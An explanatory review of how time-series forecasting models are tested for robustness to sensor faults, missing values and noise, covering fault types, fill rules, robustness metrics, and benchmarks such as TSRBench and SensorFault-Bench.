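# Robustness of Forecasting Models to Missing Values, Noise and Sensor Faults

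## Degraded observations and how forecasts are scored

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators forecast electricity demand this way, and road authorities forecast traffic. Researchers compare forecasting models by running them on recorded data and averaging how far their forecasts are from the actual values. These records are usually complete and clean. In practice, the same models depend on sensors that wear out, run low on power or lose their connection, so some past values are wrong or missing. A model is robust to these problems if its forecasts stay nearly as accurate as they were without them.

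Robustness in this sense differs from accuracy, and the two need separate measurements. The EU AI Act text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also lists them as separate requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under the Commission's current timetable, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### A small forecasting task

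A weather station might record temperature and humidity once an hour. Each recorded quantity is called a channel. Every hour, a forecaster uses the last 24 hours of readings to predict the temperature for the next three hours. Those 24 hours of readings are its input window (also called the lookback, history or context), and the next three hours are its horizon. A channel-coupled forecaster also uses humidity readings to predict temperature, while a channel-independent one uses only past temperatures, so a broken humidity sensor cannot affect its temperature forecast.

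Temperature and humidity are measured in different units, so researchers usually standardise each channel by subtracting its average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if the training temperatures average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, 20 °C becomes 1.0 and 0 °C becomes −3.0.

If the forecast is 20, 19 and 18 °C and the true temperatures are 20, 20 and 21 °C, the errors are 0, 1 and 3 degrees, or 0, 0.2 and 0.6 in standardised units. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the standardised errors, here 0.27. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, here 0.13. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so the three-degree miss makes up 90% of the MSE but 75% of the MAE. Always forecasting the training average gives an MSE of about 1 in standardised units. An MSE of 0.30 means a typical error of about 0.55 standard deviations,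 or 2.7 °C at this station.

### What goes wrong with sensors

Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues (2009), in *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, catalogued the faults they had seen in real sensor networks. Halvari, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2021), in *Robustness of AutoML for Time Series Forecasting in Sensor Networks*, list the catalogue's nine categories, which mix symptoms (spikes, stuck readings, high noise) with causes (low battery, failing connections). For simulation the symptoms matter most, and most of them fit one formula. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, write the reported value as $\beta + \alpha x + \eta$, where $x$ is the true reading. Different settings of the three extra terms give different faults:

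- Noise is a random $\eta$ that changes from reading to reading.
- An offset, or bias, is a constant $\beta$, such as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.
- A gain fault is an $\alpha$ other than 1, which stretches or flattens the whole curve.
- Drift is a $\beta$ that grows steadily with time.
- A stuck sensor reports the same value whatever $x$ does.

The formula does not cover spikes, gaps or timing errors. A spike is a single extreme reading. Gaps can be scattered missing readings or blocks lasting hours or days. Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang (2020), in *Sensor data quality*, trace gaps to congested wireless links, flat batteries, and signals obstructed by walls, people or weather. In a timing error, the reading is correct but is recorded at the wrong time because clocks disagree or records arrive late.

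The best available count of how often these faults occur is old. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010) searched the records of four research networks from the 2000s for spikes and for stretches of noise or abnormal constant values.

| Network | Faulty readings | Missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| SensorScope: 64 outdoor weather stations, six months | about 0.01%, all spikes | no figure |
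| Intel's Berkeley lab: 54 indoor nodes, about five weeks | close to 20%, noise and constant values | about half |
| Great Duck Island: 15 weather nodes, three months | about 1 in 2,000 for light sensors, fewer for the others; mostly spikes | at every node, over 60% on at least 18 days |
| Lake Fulmor: nine buoys, one day | 35% at the worst buoy, noise and constant values | no figure |

Fault rates vary so widely that there is no single "realistic" rate for a test to copy. The averages also hide when and where the faults occurred. In the Intel lab, the faulty readings came in one run over the last few days, when the batteries of all the nodes failed at about the same time. At Lake Fulmor, a bad converter board corrupted the readings from four buoys but not the other five. These were small, mostly battery-powered experiments, and faults in a modern power plant may be quite different.

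The counts of wrong readings are probably also too low. Sharma and colleagues had no independent record of the true values, so they found faults by rules, statistical models and visual inspection, all of which depend on a reading looking abnormal. A thermometer with an offset may not look abnormal, because it still shows the normal daily rise and fall. They did not count offset, gain and drift faults from bad calibration, and they describe detecting these as an open problem. Their count also omits timing errors.

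Research attention has not followed these proportions. Of the 57 papers on sensor data quality that Teh and colleagues reviewed, 32 deal with outliers, 16 with missing data, 12 each with drift and offset, and 7 with constant values. These counts don't measure how often each fault occurs in the field, but comparing them with the four networks suggests that researchers study isolated extreme readings more than their share of the damage justifies, and long gaps less.

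Another weakness of simulated faults is that researchers nearly always inject them one at a time, while real sensors often fail in several ways together. Attarha and Förster heated one carbon dioxide sensor to age it, let soil collect on a cheap temperature and humidity sensor, and compared an already aged sensor with a new one. The aged humidity sensor's readings matched no single fault in the list. An ageing polymer film can shift the readings, rescale them and make them drift, all in the same week. Attarha and Förster recommend simulating noise, offset and gain together. Testing a model on each fault alone does not establish that it can handle the combined faults of a dirty sensor.

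### Declared faults, silent faults and fill rules

A lost reading usually leaves a gap in the record, so software can mark the value as missing and the forecaster can receive the mark. This is a declared fault. A stuck or drifting sensor produces a silent fault, because it keeps sending ordinary-looking numbers with no mark.

A declared fault can easily become a silent one by accident. Most forecasting models need a number in every position of the input window, so someone has to choose a fill rule, which replaces each missing value with zero, the training average, the last reading before the gap, or an estimate from neighbouring readings. In standardised units, zero is the training average, which is 15 °C at the example station. But if the zero goes in before standardisation, the model receives a temperature of 0 °C, three standard deviations below average. Repeating the last reading makes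 the gap look like a stuck sensor. Any of these rules turns a declared fault into a silent one unless the input also marks which values were filled. A test with missing values therefore evaluates a model together with its fill rule, and changing only the rule can change the result.

The position of a gap matters as much as its size. If six of the 24 hourly readings are missing, the input counts as "25% missing" wherever the gaps fall. When the six are removed at random, almost every missing reading has an observed one within an hour or two. When the latest six are removed, the most recent reading available is six hours old, so a one-hour forecast is in effect a seven-hour forecast.

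### Why tests damage the input and keep the true future

In nearly all the relevant tests, researchers damage the input window but leave the target, the true future, unchanged. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* that when the clean and damaged histories have the same target, any change in error must come from the injected fault. Users of a temperature forecast also want to know the actual temperature, not what a stuck thermometer will report. If the fault continued into the target, a model that repeated the stuck value would get a perfect score.

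This is hard to arrange with real faults, because the broken sensor is often the only one recording the values to be forecast. Attarha and Förster solved this by running healthy sensors next to degraded ones, which gave them datasets covering days rather than years. Most researchers simulate faults instead, and then have to pick a severity, a setting that runs from no damage to the strongest damage in the test. Windmann and colleagues state that they chose their severities to make datasets comparable and did not estimate them from how often faults occur in the field, so a result at "medium severity" is relative to the test's own scale.

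Damaging the training data shows how faults affect learning, while damaging only the input window shows how they affect the forecasts of a model that is already trained. Halvari and colleagues froze one fifth of a Montreal temperature series and trained automated model-building tools on it. When the frozen part was the fourth fifth of the series, five runs of Microsoft's tool had MAEs between 6.9 and 59.6, compared with 4.4 to 4.5 on clean data.

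### Why clean error cannot reveal sensitivity

The model with the lowest clean error, meaning its average error on undamaged windows, is not necessarily the safest one under faults, as a short calculation shows.

A linear forecaster multiplies each reading $x_i$ in the window by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Let noise $e_i$ disturb each reading, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent from one reading to the next and unrelated to the weather. The forecast then moves by $\sum_i w_i e_i$, and the new error is the old error minus that sum. Squaring it gives the old squared error, a cross term, and the square of the noise sum. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has no connection to the old error. In the square of the noise sum, products of two different $e_i$ also average to zero, which leaves $s^2 w_i^2$ for each reading. So:

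$$\text{fault-time MSE} = \text{clean MSE} + s^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

Fault-time error here means the average error when the input window is degraded and the true future is unchanged. A linear forecaster's sensitivity to noise depends only on the sum of its squared weights, and forecasters with the same clean error can have different sums. For example, suppose two thermometers agree exactly on clean data. One forecaster copies the first thermometer (weights 1 and 0), another averages the two (½ and ½), and a third takes five times the first minus four times the second (5 and −4). All three give the same forecast on clean data, so minimising clean error cannot choose between them. With noise variance $s^2 = 0.25$, however, noise adds 0.25 to the MSE of the first forecaster, 0.125 to that of the second and 10.25 to that of the third.

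Real sensors rarely duplicate each other exactly, but readings from neighbouring hours and stations come close, so models with very different weights can have similar errors on clean data. For neural networks, the formula holds approximately when the noise is small, with the slope of the forecast in each input replacing the weight. Spikes and long gaps are too large for that approximation, so their effect can only be measured by testing the model.

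The same calculation can be applied to two plausible forecasters with invented error figures. The last-value forecaster repeats the latest reading, so its only weight is 1 and its squared weights sum to 1. The other forecaster averages the last 24 readings, each with weight 1/24, so its squared weights sum to 1/24. On clean data, the last-value forecaster has the lower MSE, 0.30 compared with 0.35. Adding noise of variance 0.25 (a standard deviation of 2.5 °C at the example station) raises its MSE to 0.55, while the MSE of the 24-step average rises only to about 0.36.

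Mixing some noisy windows into the test data does not solve the problem. If a share $p$ of the windows is noisy, the last-value forecaster scores $0.30 + 0.25p$ and the 24-step average about $0.35 + 0.01p$, so the fragile last-value forecaster ranks first until $p$ reaches about 21%. In the Intel lab data, close to 20% of the readings were faulty, and because the faults came in one run, the share of affected windows would be about the same. With noise of the size assumed here, the two forecasters would therefore score almost the same over the whole deployment, at 0.350 and 0.352. That single average would hide the fact that the last-value forecaster was slightly better for weeks and far worse for the last few days.

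There is evidence from real forecasting data that averages hide changes of rank like this one. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compared 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series and split the scores by condition. NHITS, a neural network, had the lowest average error, but it led only at the last step of the horizon. At the first step, two classical methods, ETS and Theta, beat everything else. On the 10% of series that were hardest for a simple baseline, exponential smoothing (an average that gives older values less weight) came first. *ModelRadar* also reports expected shortfall, the average error over the 10% of series on which a method does worst. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, ranked second on this measure despite ranking poorly overall, while ETS ranked second overall but did badly on this measure.

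ETS and Theta also beat NHITS on what Cerqueira and colleagues call anomalies, which are target values outside the 99% prediction range of a seasonal baseline. This is not quite evidence of robustness to faults, because the researchers injected no faults into the inputs and their series are not hourly sensor data. The study supports the general point that one average can hide the conditions under which the best model changes, but it doesn't show which models tolerate bad sensors.

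### Measures of robustness, and what each leaves out

Several measures are in use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same two models. Averaging over a day protects the 24-step average against noise but not against another fault, a constant offset. If every reading is offset by half a standard deviation, the 24-step average and the last-value forecast both shift by the full 0.5, because the weights in each sum to 1. Both MSEs then rise by 0.25, provided the clean errors average out to zero.

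| | Clean error | Fault-time error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, noise | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.83 |
| 24-step average, noise | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Last value, offset | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.83 |
| 24-step average, offset | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.71 |

Fault-time error is the measure closest to what a user experiences while the sensor is broken. It does not separate sensitivity to faults from ordinary accuracy, since a model can score well under faults only because its error on clean data was low. It is also an average, so it can hide rare, large errors. For example, if a spike of 7.5 standard deviations falls at a random place in the 24-hour window, it affects the last-value forecaster only when it hits the final reading, which happens in one window out of 24. The expected squared error rises by 56 in that window, but the average rise across all windows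 is 2.3.

The degradation difference is the error during a fault minus the error on clean data, so it measures how much error the fault adds. It is hard to compare across datasets because it doesn't account for the size of the clean error. An added error of 0.05 is minor when the clean error is 0.60 but severe when it is 0.02.

The degradation ratio divides the error during the fault by the clean error instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that the error has doubled. Benchmark designers like ratios because they can be compared across datasets. But because the clean error is in the denominator, the ratio favors inaccurate models. If a fault adds 0.30 to the error of two models, one with a clean error of 0.30 doubles to 0.60, while one with a clean error of 0.60 rises by only half, to 0.90. The second model gets the better ratio even though its forecasts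 are worse both before and during the fault. The offset rows of the table show a milder case, in which the 24-step average has the better ratio but the higher error. Improving a model can also make its ratio worse. If the first model's clean error is halved to 0.15 and the fault still adds 0.30, its error during the fault falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but its ratio rises from 2 to 3.

When a test includes several faults, averaging the results can hide one catastrophic failure among several harmless ones. The worst-case score avoids this by taking the highest ratio (or the highest error) over all the faults in the test. However, it depends heavily on which faults are included. Adding one harsher fault can change how the models rank, and the score doesn't reflect faults left out of the test. Two models may also have their worst cases under different faults, so their scores may not compare them under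 the same conditions. Windmann and colleagues average over severities within each fault before they take the maximum, so "worst case" doesn't necessarily refer to the most severe damage. They report the worst-case ratio together with clean error and worst-case fault-time error because any one of these numbers can be misleading on its own.

The breakdown point is the amount of damage at which a model's error passes a limit chosen to suit the forecast's use. It is useful to an operator who wants to know, for example, how many road detectors can fail before the traffic forecast becomes useless. With a limit of 0.50, the last-value forecaster breaks down at a noise level of about 0.45 standard deviations and the 24-step average at about 1.9. The ranking of the two models depends on the limit. At 0.33, the 24-step average fails before any noise is added, because its clean error is already 0.35,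 while the last-value forecaster breaks down at a noise level of about 0.17. The breakdown point also doesn't show what happens past the limit, where one model may get slowly worse and another may produce nonsense.

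## Added noise and masked values: TSRBench and the checks in model papers

The most common robustness test is a short experiment near the end of a paper that proposes a new forecasting model. The researchers add noise to the inputs or delete some values at random, then compare their model with a few others. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the researchers choose both how the data is corrupted and which models to compare.

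### A robustness table from one model paper

In *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose SCPaT, a Transformer model. Transformers are neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of their input. Many forecasting Transformers first cut the history into patches, short runs of consecutive readings that are all the same length. SCPaT instead uses longer segments where the series is steady and shorter ones where it changes quickly.

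To simulate missing data, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the input values, chosen at random, with zeros. They used two seven-channel datasets of load and temperature from electricity transformers, ETTh1 with hourly readings and ETTm2 with readings every 15 minutes. Each model used 96 readings to forecast the next 96. The two comparison models were PatchTST, a channel-independent model with equal-length patches, and iTransformer, a channel-coupled one. The table gives the models' MSEs and the degradation ratios calculated from them.

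| | ETTm2, clean | ETTm2, 30% missing | Ratio | ETTh1, clean | ETTh1, 30% missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPaT | 0.173 | 0.452 | 2.61 | 0.370 | 0.459 | 1.24 |
| iTransformer | 0.180 | 0.596 | 3.31 | 0.386 | 0.500 | 1.30 |
| PatchTST | 0.181 | 0.709 | 3.92 | 0.414 | 0.511 | 1.23 |

SCPaT had the lowest error at every missing rate on both datasets. The ETTm2 results suggest that it is more robust, because the three models have almost equal errors on clean data and their errors diverge widely as more values go missing. The ETTh1 results are less convincing, because SCPaT's lead over PatchTST is already 0.044 on clean data and grows only to 0.052 with 30% missing. PatchTST also has a marginally better ratio there.

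Losing 30% of the readings nearly quadruples PatchTST's error on ETTm2 but raises it by less than a quarter on ETTh1, so the missing rate is a poor measure of severity across datasets.

Filling masked values with zeros probably causes much of the damage. If the masking comes after standardisation, as is usual with these datasets, each zero is a silent fault, a false reading equal to the training average. The masking itself removes little information. When 30% of readings are missing at random, both neighbours of a missing reading are also missing only 9% of the time, so simple interpolation could repair most gaps. The experiment therefore measures how well the models tolerate false zeros, not how well they cope with lost data.

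The result is also limited because Huang and colleagues compare SCPaT with eight models on clean data but only two on missing data. They leave out MSPatch, the closest competitor on clean data in this setting, with MSEs of 0.372 on ETTh1 and 0.175 on ETTm2. They remove SCPaT's components one at a time only on clean data, so they have no evidence that the variable segments make it robust. The segments might even be a weakness on missing data, because a false zero in a calm stretch raises the local variation that SCPaT uses to place segment boundaries.

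One result for the rival model, iTransformer, is odd. When 5% of the ETTm2 readings are missing, its MSE rises from 0.180 to 0.249 and its MAE from 0.264 to 0.441. The variance of the error sizes, which equals the MSE minus the square of the MAE, would then have halved from 0.110 to 0.055. Losing one reading in twenty would have made the errors both much larger and much more uniform. That is possible, but a mistake in the table seems at least as likely.

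In a second test, the researchers added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9 to ETTh1 and to a weather dataset with 21 channels. They report that error rose less for SCPaT than for PatchTST, iTransformer and the convolutional network TimesNet, but they show the results only in a graph.

These experiments do show that SCPaT forecasts better than the models it was compared with, given this damage and this fill rule. Such tests can also show that the best model on clean data is sensitive to noise. *Baguan-TS* (2026) added three kinds of noise to French electricity prices. The rival model TabPFN-TS had the best score on clean prices, but its performance fell sharply under Gaussian noise, especially once the noise reached a tenth of the series' standard deviation.

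### How TSRBench generates its corruptions

A shared benchmark takes the choice of damage away from the people proposing each new model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions*, introduced one called *TSRBench*. Its public toolkit creates damaged copies of any time series, and a script reproduces the benchmark on six datasets: four electricity transformer records, household electricity consumption and weather. Each dataset gets six types of corruption at five severity levels:

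- A level shift moves a run of readings up or down by a constant amount.
- An exponential spike rises to a peak and falls back over several readings.
- An impulse changes a single reading.
- Gaussian noise disturbs every reading.
- Missing values are runs of readings replaced with zero.
- The combined type contains level shifts, spikes and impulses.

The toolkit standardises each channel, then places faults at random times using a Poisson process with a fixed average rate. It draws the length of each level shift, spike and gap from geometric distributions, so most are short and a few are long.

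The toolkit sets the size of a shift, spike or impulse using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. The SPOT algorithm uses the most extreme readings in a channel to estimate a threshold that readings would exceed with a small probability $q$. A lower $q$ gives a higher threshold and a larger fault. By default the toolkit estimates separate upper and lower thresholds, and each fault is equally likely to go up or down.

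| Level | Events per 1,000 readings | Average length of a level shift | $q$ | Readings inside a level shift | Standard deviation of Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.0016 | 1.2% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.0016 | 3.6% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.0004 | 4.8% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.0004 | 9.6% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 0.0001 | 12% | 0.8 |

The fifth column is the event rate times the average length, ignoring overlaps. The severity levels differ mostly in how often readings are affected. In a channel with normally distributed readings, the three values of $q$ correspond to thresholds of about 2.9, 3.4 and 3.7 standard deviations. From level 1 to level 5, the threshold grows by about a quarter, while the share of affected readings grows tenfold.

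In a window of 96 readings, the chance that a level shift affects a given channel is about 18% at level 1 and just under 60% at level 5. For a channel-independent model, the average error at level 1 is therefore taken mostly over undamaged windows and can hide failures in the rest.

Kim and colleagues call the corruptions realistic because their size is extrapolated from each channel's extremes. This is better than using one arbitrary spike size for every dataset, but it does not model sensor failure, since a broken thermometer's readings need not be close to the most extreme temperatures on record. The extrapolation can also produce faults that are far too large, and the toolkit has a separate check for channels where this happens.

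The toolkit omits common faults such as stuck sensors, slow drifts, gain faults and timing errors. Its threshold rule also excludes small offsets, which are the hardest faults to notice. Because it draws faults separately for each channel, it doesn't reproduce a bad converter board or a flat battery that affects several sensors at once. Two faults never affect the same reading, even in the combined type, whereas every reading from Attarha and Förster's aged humidity sensor had several things wrong with it.

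Lengths are counted in readings, so an average level shift at level 5 lasts 15 hours in the hourly data but two and a half hours in the weather data, which has a reading every ten minutes. Both are short compared with the failure in the Intel lab, which lasted for days.

The toolkit damages the whole series, including the part a model has to forecast. Scoring against the true future therefore requires taking the input window from the damaged copy and the target from the original.

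### Local Geometry Attention

Kim and colleagues introduced the benchmark together with a method for resisting such faults, Local Geometry Attention. It changes how a Transformer decides which parts of the history matter. In ordinary attention, the model turns each part of the input into vectors called a query, a key and a value. To update one part, it compares that part's query $q$ with the key $k$ of every part, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The usual score is a dot product, divided by a constant that depends on the vector length $d$:

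$$\text{score}(q,k) = \frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A dot product gets larger when the key gets larger, so a spike can get a large attention weight just because it is big. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, the query is 1, a healthy key is 1 and the key from a spike is 6. The scores are then 1 and 6. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the spike gets more than 99% of the weight even though the healthy key matches the query exactly.

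Local Geometry Attention scores by distance instead. The notes on this paper in *Time Series*, a collection of summaries of conference papers, describe the new score as a negative Mahalanobis distance that adapts to the query. In its squared form, this is

$$\text{score}(q,k) = -(q-k)^\top M_q\,(q-k)$$

where the matrix $M_q$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts. With $M_q = 1$ in the same example, the healthy key scores 0 and the spike scores −25, which leaves the spike with practically no weight. The model learns a different measure of distance for each query, so a difference that matters in one part of the series can count for little in another. Kim and colleagues derive this from local Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby observations and lets the meaning of "nearby" vary from place to place.

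The protection is limited if the fault affects the part of the series that supplies the query, because the query then changes too and the closest keys may belong to other damaged parts.

Kim and colleagues report that the method significantly reduces degradation on their benchmark and consistently outperforms both Transformer and linear models. The benchmark suits the method because most of its faults are spikes and level shifts, which a distance score should handle best. But the faults are generated by a published procedure with a fixed random seed, so other groups can test their own models on the same corruptions. This makes the claim much easier to check than the one for SCPaT.

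*SACQ* (2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that "flatten readouts can degrade rapidly" under spikes and level shifts. A flatten readout, the last layer in some forecasting models, joins the representations of all the patches end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix of fixed weights. Each position in the window therefore affects the forecast directly through its own weights, and the readout cannot reduce those weights when a position looks wrong.

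### How the type of damage changes the ranking

A model may handle one type of data damage well and another badly. In *Distributed JEPA*, Toderean, Cioara and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting energy use and solar generation 24 hours ahead. One was a Transformer trained directly for the task. The other was a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which first learns to predict an internal representation of the hidden part of a series. Separate decoders then turn that representation into energy values. The researchers hoped this design would keep the model from fitting high-frequency noise.

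JEPA lost less accuracy than the Transformer in most of the degradation settings, and the researchers single out its robustness to missing data. The building data give a fairer test of robustness than the solar data, because the two models performed about equally well on clean building data. On clean solar data, JEPA explained 73% to 88% of the variance at nine of ten sites it had not seen in training, while the Transformer explained less than 45%.

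*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026), a study of nuclear fusion data, contains a clear reversal. It uses TokaMark, a set of 14 prediction tasks based on records from MAST, a British experimental reactor that confined hot plasma with magnetic fields. Most of the study concerns Task 4-4, in which a model uses 150 milliseconds of readings from 18 channels to forecast the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds later. A sudden fall in this current is a sign of a disruption, a loss of control that can damage the reactor. Gupta also tried Task 4-5, which involves forecasting magnetic signals, but dropped it because no model did better than predicting the average.

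The score is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the true values, so a model that always predicts the average would score 1.0. On clean data, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the window one step at a time, scored 0.50 and a convolutional network scored 0.53. When Gupta set half of all input values to zero at random, the LSTM's error rose by 57%, to 0.78, while the convolutional network's tripled to 1.59. When the zeros instead covered the last fifth of the window, the LSTM did worse, scoring 1.55 compared with the convolutional network's 0.89. If a paper reports only one of these tests, the model that looks more robust depends on which test it chose.

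The LSTM bases its forecast on its state after the final step, so a run of zeros at the end can displace information from earlier readings. Zeros at the start did not harm its forecasts, even when they covered 60% of the window. *Taming the Recent-Data Bias* describes excessive reliance on the latest observations as a general weakness of existing forecasters.

### How the fill rule changes the result

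Gupta repeated the tests with two other fill rules, the training average of each channel and the last valid reading. With half of the values missing at random, switching from zeros to the last valid reading cut the added error from 57% to about zero for the LSTM and from 85% to slightly below zero for a Transformer. The models and the missing positions were the same, so filling with zeros had caused nearly all of the added error.

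This repair works so well because the plasma current barely changes from one step to the next. The window has 600 steps, each a quarter of a millisecond long. If half of the readings are missing at random, the latest available one is on average only one step old. Even 50% random masking therefore removes almost nothing that a forecaster needs from a slowly changing signal with frequent readings.

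It also differs from the gaps in the real records. In 300 MAST experiments, Gupta found that the plasma current was never missing. Two other instruments lacked about 15% of their readings. Their gaps always came in a single block at the start and covered the same moments, because the instruments shared a trigger that sometimes fired late.

Carrying the last reading forward helps less when a long block is missing at the end of the window, because the reading is older by the end of the gap. With the last 10% of the window missing, this method cut the LSTM's added error from 212% to 1.7%. With 20% missing, the added error was 15% after filling. Gupta writes in the abstract that the method offers little help when the end of the window is damaged, but this is true only of longer gaps. When half of the window was missing, filling with the training average gave an error of 1.88, compared with 1.55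 when the zeros were left in place.

Gupta's overall Robustness Score has the same problem. It averages clean error divided by fault-time error over all the damage scenarios, but only with missing values filled with zeros. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scores highest at 0.84, and the Transformer is well behind at 0.77 despite having the lowest clean error. Yet when half of the values were missing at random and filled with zeros, the Transformer's error rose by 85%, compared with 145% for XGBoost. The Transformer's error did not rise at all when the last reading was carried forward, which is the fill rule Gupta recommends by default. The comparison with XGBoost is also uneven, because Gupta damaged summary statistics for XGBoost and the actual readings for the other models.

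The sizes of all these effects are uncertain. Gupta trained each model once, on 200 of the 9,270 available training experiments, and tested it on 50. Gupta asserts that the small training set does not affect the pattern of degradation, but did not test this.

The best fill rule also depends on what the forecast is for. Gupta turned the forecasts into alarms that go off when the predicted current drops below a threshold. On clean data, the LSTM's alarm caught 52% of disruptions. When the last quarter of the window was set to zero, it caught none. When that quarter was filled with the training average, it caught all 50, even though this rule had made the forecasts worse. Gupta treats this as a recovery, but the fill itself may be setting off the alarm, since it is suspicious that the alarm caught about twice as many disruptions with a quarter of its data missing. Every test experiment ended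 in a disruption, so an alarm that always sounded would also have scored 100%.

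## Simulated sensor faults in industrial data: SensorFault-Bench

TSRBench does not include stuck sensors, gain faults or timing errors, all of which occur in industrial plants. Alexander Windmann of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg led the work on two benchmarks that do. The first, from 2025, summarizes a model's robustness in one number. The second, SensorFault-Bench, came out in May 2026 and uses three numbers.

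### One score for all disturbances

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, simulate ten disturbances, among them noise, offsets, frozen sensors, gaps and changes of sampling rate. Each has a severity $s$ that runs from 0 to 1. The score for one disturbance $d$ compares the error $E_0$ on a clean window with the error $E_s$ on the same window at severity $s$:

$$R_d = \text{average over windows of } \int_0^1 \frac{E_0}{E_s}\, ds$$

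This is the reciprocal of the degradation ratio, so 1 still means no loss but a failing model scores near 0. In practice, the researchers raise the severity in steps of 1% and average the results. The overall score is the product of the scores for all the disturbances.

SensorFault-Bench trained more than 10,000 models, covering nine architectures and six datasets on electricity use, electrical transformers, water treatment and water quality. Each model used 90 readings to forecast the next 30, and the disturbances affected 10% of the sensors. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

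| Model | Type | Clean MSE | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | linear | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Informer | Transformer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RIMs | recurrent, in separate modules | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| MLP | simple feed-forward network | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| TCN | convolutional | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GRU | recurrent | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | recurrent | 0.50 | 0.64 |
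| Mamba | state-space | 0.72 | 0.52 |

DLinear, which forecasts the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, had the lowest error on clean data and by far the lowest robustness score. The three recurrent models, which read the window one step at a time, had the highest robustness scores. Smaller differences mean little, because a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.38 across datasets. Windmann and colleagues write that Mamba did poorly on robustness, but its score is the fourth highest of the nine models.

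SensorFault-Bench suggests that recurrent models do well because they rely mostly on recent readings, so earlier faults affect them less. Gupta's LSTM fits this explanation because zeros at the start of the window did not harm its forecasts, but zeros at the end ruined them. If this explanation is right, recurrent models lose their advantage when a fault is still present when the forecast is made.

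The scores do not justify replacing DLinear with an LSTM. DLinear's score of 0.28 is the product of ten equal factors of about 0.88, each corresponding to an error increase of about 14%. By this rough estimate, a typical disturbance raises DLinear's MSE from 0.26 to about 0.29, still far below the LSTM's 0.50 on clean data.

### Multiplying, averaging or taking the worst

An invented example shows another weakness of the product. Model A handles two faults well and nearly fails under a third, while model B is mediocre under all three.

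| | Product | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Model B: 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A score of 0.1 corresponds to roughly a tenfold error and 0.45 to a little more than a doubling, yet the products are almost the same. Windmann and colleagues rejected the mean because it can dilute a complete failure, and here it does rank model A first. They rejected the lowest score because it ignores gradual losses under the other faults, and a model scoring 0.1 on all three faults would indeed tie with model A. But the product doesn't show whether a model failed severely under one fault or had smaller losses under several.

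The product of the scores also depends on the number of tests. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and ten multiply to 0.35. Two of the ten disturbances apply only to discrete signals, which some datasets don't have.

A less obvious problem is that the formula divides the errors window by window before averaging, which limits how much one very bad forecast can affect the score. Suppose a fault leaves the error at 0.3 in nine out of ten windows and raises it from 0.3 to 30 in the tenth. The score is 0.90, which looks like a mild loss, but the average error has risen almost elevenfold, from 0.3 to 3.27.

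The missing-data test changes which stretch of the series the model has to forecast, so the errors on clean and damaged data are measured against different targets. Removing more readings sometimes improved the score.

### The faults and the scoring in SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues dropped all of these choices in SensorFault-Bench. They keep the true future values fixed in every test, average the errors before dividing, and report the result for the worst fault instead of a product. Each of the eight faults acts on standardised readings and grows linearly from no effect at severity 0 to the strength in the table at severity 1.

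| Class | Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | adds 0.75 standard deviations to every reading |
| Value | Attenuation | multiplies every reading by 0.25 |
| Value | Noise | adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Value | Spike | adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading |
| Timing | TimeStretch | replays half of the window five times too slowly |
| Timing | TimeCompress | replays half of the window ten times too fast, then repeats the final reading |
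| Availability | StuckSensor | repeats one reading for the rest of the window |
| Availability | MissingData | fills a gap of half the window, in all channels at once, with the last reading before it |

Drift here means a constant offset, not one that grows with time. Attenuation shrinks standardised values, so it pulls readings towards the training average rather than towards zero. At the example weather station, where the average is 15 °C, a true temperature of 25 °C would become 17.5 °C.

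Higher severity makes a fault stronger and also spreads it to more channels. Except for MissingData, each fault affects one channel at the lowest severities and half of the continuous channels at the highest. On the seven-channel ETTh1 data, one channel is faulty up to a severity of one third, two up to two thirds, three between two thirds and 1, and four at 1.

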